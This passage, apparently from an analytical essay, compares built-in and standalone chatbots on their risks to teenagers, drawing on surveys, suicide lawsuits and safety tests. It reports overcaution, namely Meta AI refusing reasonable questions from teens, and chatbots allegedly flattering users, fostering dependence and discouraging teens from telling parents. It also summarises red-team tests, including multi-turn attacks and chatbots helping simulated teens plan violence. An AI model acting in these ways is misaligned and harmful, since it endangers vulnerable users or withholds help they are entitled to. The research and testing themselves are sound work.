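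The same figures limit how many teenagers could have been using AI only because Meta offered it. In all, 64% used some chatbot and 59% used ChatGPT, Meta AI's biggest standalone rival, so about 5% used chatbots but not ChatGPT. Since 20% used Meta AI, at least about three-quarters of its teenage users must also have used ChatGPT. The survey can't show whether some of them started with Meta AI and then moved on to ChatGPT. Still, removing Meta AI from Instagram would have left most of its teenage users with another chatbot they already used.

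This applies to Meta AI, not to built-in assistants in general. Pew asked about only six chatbots, which did not include My AI or Grok. It also did not ask about AI summaries in search results, which three-quarters of the children in Common Sense Media's survey used. These summaries may well reach more American children than any other AI, though the two surveys covered different ages and asked different questions. Teenagers may also forget an assistant they opened by accident, or not think of it as a chatbot.

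How teenagers use a chatbot probably matters more than whether they have tried it. In the Pew Research Center's *How Teens Use and View AI* (2026), 16% of teenagers said they had used chatbots for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice. Common Sense Media (2025) puts the share who use AI for companionship at three in four. The two organisations are almost certainly counting different things, and neither figure separates built-in assistants from standalone ones.

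OpenAI says teenagers spend an average of under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, and that nearly nine in ten of those who use it do so for learning, information, skills or productivity (Levy, 2026, *Eight states sue OpenAI saying ChatGPT hurt kids and lied to adults*). These figures are reassuring about the typical teenager, but they are little evidence about one who talks to it for three hours a night. Meta and Snap don't appear to have published comparable figures for their assistants.

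### Deaths and lawsuits

In October 2024 Megan Garcia sued over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, Sewell Setzer, who had used Character.AI. On 7 January 2026 Character.AI and Google agreed to settle, and the federal court in Florida dismissed the case, according to JURIST's *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuit linked to teen suicide* (2026). The parties had 90 days to finalise the agreement or reopen the case. Nolan (2026) reported in *Google and Character.AI agree to settle lawsuits over teen suicides* that the companies had also agreed "in principle" to settle several other families' lawsuits. Google was involved partly because it had rehired Character.AI's founders.

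The settlement did not establish whether the chatbot caused Setzer's death. A company may settle because it expects to lose or because it wants to avoid months of publicity about a child's death, and outsiders can't tell which.

The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, accuse ChatGPT of coaching him to kill himself. In November 2025, OpenAI denied that ChatGPT had caused his death. According to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen’s Death by Suicide* (2025), the company said the chatbot had directed him to seek help more than 100 times, and that he had told it he had suicidal thoughts for several years before he used it.

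His history matters to causation because a chatbot can't have started something that began years earlier, though it could have made it worse. The hundred referrals help OpenAI less than they seem to, because they suggest that ChatGPT repeatedly responded to signs of danger and the conversations continued anyway. A court will have to look at what the other replies contained.

Raine's case is now part of a larger proceeding. In January 2026 a San Francisco judge coordinated 13 lawsuits that blame ChatGPT for mental-health problems and suicides, according to the Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026). Coordination lets the parties deal with shared evidence and legal questions together, but it does not decide who is right. Lawyers filed four more private cases in October and expect them to join the proceeding.

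Florida then sued OpenAI in June 2026, and eight more states (Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia) sued on 14 October. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) points out that the October complaints share lawyers and long identical passages. They are therefore closer to one set of allegations than to eight.

The states mainly accuse OpenAI of promoting ChatGPT as safe when it gave dangerous medical advice, fed delusions, and assisted or failed to discourage violence and suicide. They also allege that the company made the chatbot flatter people and imitate human emotion so that they would depend on it, and that it collected children's data without proper consent. Arizona adds that ChatGPT sometimes discouraged teenagers from telling parents or friends what they had told it. OpenAI replies that it has built protections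 for teenagers and wants rules for the whole industry. No court appears to have ruled on the states' claims by early December.

Much of this could also apply to Snap's My AI or Meta's characters. West Virginia sued Snap three weeks after it sued OpenAI, making a similar claim that the company had misled parents about a chatbot's safety.

Lawsuit counts can't establish which kind is riskier. ChatGPT has nearly half of the American chatbot market, according to the states, so it would attract more claims than its rivals even if it were equally safe. Families also need access to the conversations to bring a case, and lawyers tend to sue where others have already made progress. The deaths show only that a chatbot can be involved in a fatal case without being built into a social network.

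The length of the relationship may matter more. *Online Harms AI Audit* (Steel, Owen and Bridgman, 2026), a study from McGill University in Canada, reports that Setzer had talked to his companion for months. It also cites an analysis of Reddit's largest forum on AI companionship, which found that such relationships form most often on general-purpose assistants like ChatGPT, not on products sold as companions. People who post there aren't typical users. But if the finding holds more widely, people could come to confide in Meta AI too, since it remembers them and appears alongside their chats with friends. Long use isn't always necessary for harm, though, as Wongbandue's exchange with Big sis Billie was only about a thousand words.

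### The same requests put to different chatbots

Tests that put the same requests to several chatbots avoid the problem of unequal use. In a test published in 2026, testers for CNN and the Center for Countering Digital Hate posed as 13-year-old boys and asked ten chatbots for help with school shootings, knife attacks, assassinations and bombings, according to Engadget's *Most AI chatbots will help users plan violent attacks, study finds*. Across all ten, about three-quarters of the responses gave some assistance, and 12% discouraged the user.

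| Chatbot | Usual setting | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | Standalone | Assisted in 100% of responses |
| Meta AI | Built-in | Assisted in 97% |
| ChatGPT | Standalone | Assisted in 61% |
| My AI | Built-in | Refused in more than half |
| Claude | Standalone | Refused in more than half and discouraged violence in 76% |

The ChatGPT figure comes from Harici's *AI chatbots including ChatGPT and DeepSeek helped users plan violent attacks*, and the others from Security Management's *For Violent Attackers, AI Chatbots Prove Dangerously Helpful*. The test included only two built-in assistants. One ranked second from the bottom and the other was among the best two, which suggests that the company's choices mattered far more than placement.

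My AI's good result on violence may not extend to sex, secrecy and drugs, the main subjects of Utah's complaint, because a chatbot can respond safely on one subject but not on another. The answers counted as "assisted" also vary in severity. ChatGPT's failures included giving campus maps to a user interested in school violence, which was a bad answer in context but involved information that is often public.

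Steel and colleagues tested four chatbots in May and June 2026 and got a very different result for Meta AI. They used one language model to play a determined user, who began with an innocent question and worked towards a harmful request over several turns. A second model scored the replies, and they counted an attack as successful only if a reply was convincing and specific. The requests covered six kinds of harm named in a Canadian online-safety bill, including inducing a child to self-harm, inciting violence and finding tools to make intimate images without consent.

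The study ran 60 attacks on each of seven systems. Three attacks (5%) succeeded against Meta AI, compared with 38% against the consumer version of ChatGPT and 67% against that of Gemini. Meta's separate filter often blocked the conversation before the model could answer. If the test were repeated, chance alone could easily produce one or six successes against Meta AI, but not the 40 or so recorded against Gemini.

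Neither the 97% nor the 5% is a general measure of Meta AI's safety, though a critic could quote the first and a defender the second. The tests used different requests and different definitions of failure, and Meta may have changed the product between them. A filter that blocks obvious talk of self-harm may also let through a question about which rifle has the longest range.

Steel and colleagues tested Meta AI only at its own web address, using new accounts with no history, so their result is about the standalone version. It shows that a company can make a product much safer with software around the model, which Meta could also use in Instagram and WhatsApp. The study did not test whether the assistant behaves the same way in those apps.

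Tests like the McGill study don't penalize chatbots for refusing reasonable questions, so one that refused everything would score perfectly despite being useless to a worried child. In its 2025 assessment, Common Sense Media found that Meta AI often answered teenagers' reasonable questions about friendship, growing up and emotional support with "Sorry, I can't help", while it engaged with talk of eating disorders.

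Common Sense Media later tested how three standalone chatbots (ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini) and the built-in assistant Meta AI handled teenagers' mental health. It found that responses to explicit talk of suicide had improved significantly, but judged all four unsafe for the wider range of conditions that affect young people, such as anxiety, eating disorders and mania.

Meta may have better evidence than any of these testers. It paid contractors to pose as children in distress and send prompts to ChatGPT, Gemini and Character.AI without telling the companies behind them, according to The Next Web's *Meta paid contractors to pose as teens and probe rival AI chatbots*. One round that ended in August 2025 used more than 45,000 prompts. If Meta put the same prompts to its own assistant, it has the comparison that parents and regulators need, but it does not appear to have published one.

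### What a social platform could do better

A social platform has advantages in protecting users. It may have years of evidence about a person's age, which a new standalone service lacks. It already employs people to handle reports of abuse. Parents who supervise a child's Instagram account don't have to set up a second system for the assistant, and the volunteers who run a Facebook group can notice when the assistant gives a bad answer publicly.

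A standalone company can build some of this itself. OpenAI says it requires a parent's permission for users under 18 and offers break reminders and a version of ChatGPT with extra safeguards for teenagers. But Steel and colleagues found that none of the four products they tested checked a user's age, including Meta AI at its own web address, so Meta's knowledge of its users doesn't protect a child who uses Meta AI there.

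Detecting a danger doesn't ensure that a company will prevent harm either. In February 2026 an 18-year-old killed eight people in a shooting in Tumbler Ridge, Canada. OpenAI's systems had flagged the attacker's conversations months earlier, and about a dozen employees reviewed the account. Some urged the company to contact the police, but its leaders decided the case didn't meet their threshold of a "credible and imminent" threat. OpenAI banned the attacker, who opened a second account and kept using ChatGPT. Its chief executive, Sam Altman, later apologised, and the company lowered the threshold.

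A social network might have linked the two accounts through shared contacts or a phone number, though people evade bans there too. It would still have faced the harder decision of whether to call the police about a customer. Platforms have also failed to use their advantages. Reddit's moderators couldn't switch off the site's AI answers, and some Instagram users couldn't block Meta's AI profiles.

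Both kinds of company face commercial pressure to be less cautious. Steel and colleagues argue that competition corrects excessive caution, because a chatbot that refuses too much loses users to one that doesn't. Excessive permissiveness has no similar correction, because people harmed by a chatbot rarely stop using it and often nobody else hears of the harm. The pressure may be greater on a platform that sells advertisements, since each extra minute of use can earn it money, whereas a company with flat subscriptions has to pay for the computing behind each extra message. I would not give that difference much weight, because many people use standalone chatbots free of charge and the states accuse OpenAI of chasing engagement too.

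### Feedback loops in feeds and conversations

A feed learns from what people do. Someone lingers on a video about dieting, the platform shows more of them, and the person's next choice comes from a narrower selection. Li, Jiang and Liu (2026), in *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks*, argue that conversational AI may make this kind of loop tighter, for four reasons:

- A chatbot can write a new reply to suit the user, while a feed mostly chooses among existing posts.
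- People tell it directly what they fear or want, which a feed has to guess from clicks.
- Memory can carry a mistaken or harmful assumption from one session to the next.
- One assistant may advise the same person on work, shopping and relationships, and use what it learned about one in another.

A series of replies could do harm even if each one passes a safety check. For example, a chatbot might sympathise each evening with a teenager's belief that her friends secretly dislike her, until she stops calling them.

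Li and colleagues present the tighter loop as a hypothesis and don't measure its effect. The experiments they cite had mixed results. In one, three weeks of conversations with a flattering AI affected how people sought advice and how satisfied they were with real social contact. In a four-week trial, the type of chatbot or conversation that researchers assigned had no significant effect. People who chose to use the chatbot more fared worse, but they may have used it more because they were already struggling. Other research found that AI companions briefly reduced loneliness.

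Their comparison is between feeds and chatbots, so it doesn't by itself favour standalone services, which have all four features. A built-in assistant could also join the two loops. Common Sense Media's testers saw a possible example when Meta AI recommended weight-loss influencers to accounts that showed signs of an eating disorder. ChatGPT could name the same influencers, but on Instagram a girl who follows them will then see their posts in her feed, and may return to the assistant with more questions about her weight.

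That seems to me the strongest reason to suspect a built-in assistant could be worse for a vulnerable user, but it hasn't been tested. Meta could test it by randomly turning off the assistant's account recommendations for some adult volunteers but not others, then comparing the two groups' feeds and how they felt some months later.

### The two kinds compared

There is no good evidence that a built-in assistant is worse than a standalone one for a teenager who confides in a chatbot for hours. Built-in assistants look riskier for people who never chose to involve an AI, such as a woman whose photograph Grok altered or a patient who trusts a wrong summary above the search results. They can also do more total harm even if the risk to each user is lower.

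In the table, "measured" means researchers or a company have published a figure, and "inferred" means the answer follows from how the products work or from individual cases.

| | Built-in assistants | Standalone chatbots |
|---|---|---|
| Number exposed | Measured for some: 20% of American teenagers use Meta AI, and AI Overviews had over 2.5 billion monthly users. | Measured for some: 59% of American teenagers use ChatGPT, and the Gemini app has 1 billion users. |
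| Intensity of use | Unknown: Meta has reported growth in use per person, but not the amount. | Measured on average: teenagers spend under 15 minutes a day on ChatGPT, by OpenAI's count. |
| User's intent | Inferred: some people seek the assistant out, while others meet it during a search or a chat. | Inferred: people open the service on purpose, though not always for what they end up discussing. |
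| Audience | Measured for Grok on X, where the median reply in one sample had 44 views. | Inferred: usually one person, unless the user shares the conversation. |
| Oversight | Inferred: anyone can check public replies, and the company can read most private chats but not Incognito ones. | Inferred: the company can usually read chats, while outsiders depend on users, leaks and courts. |
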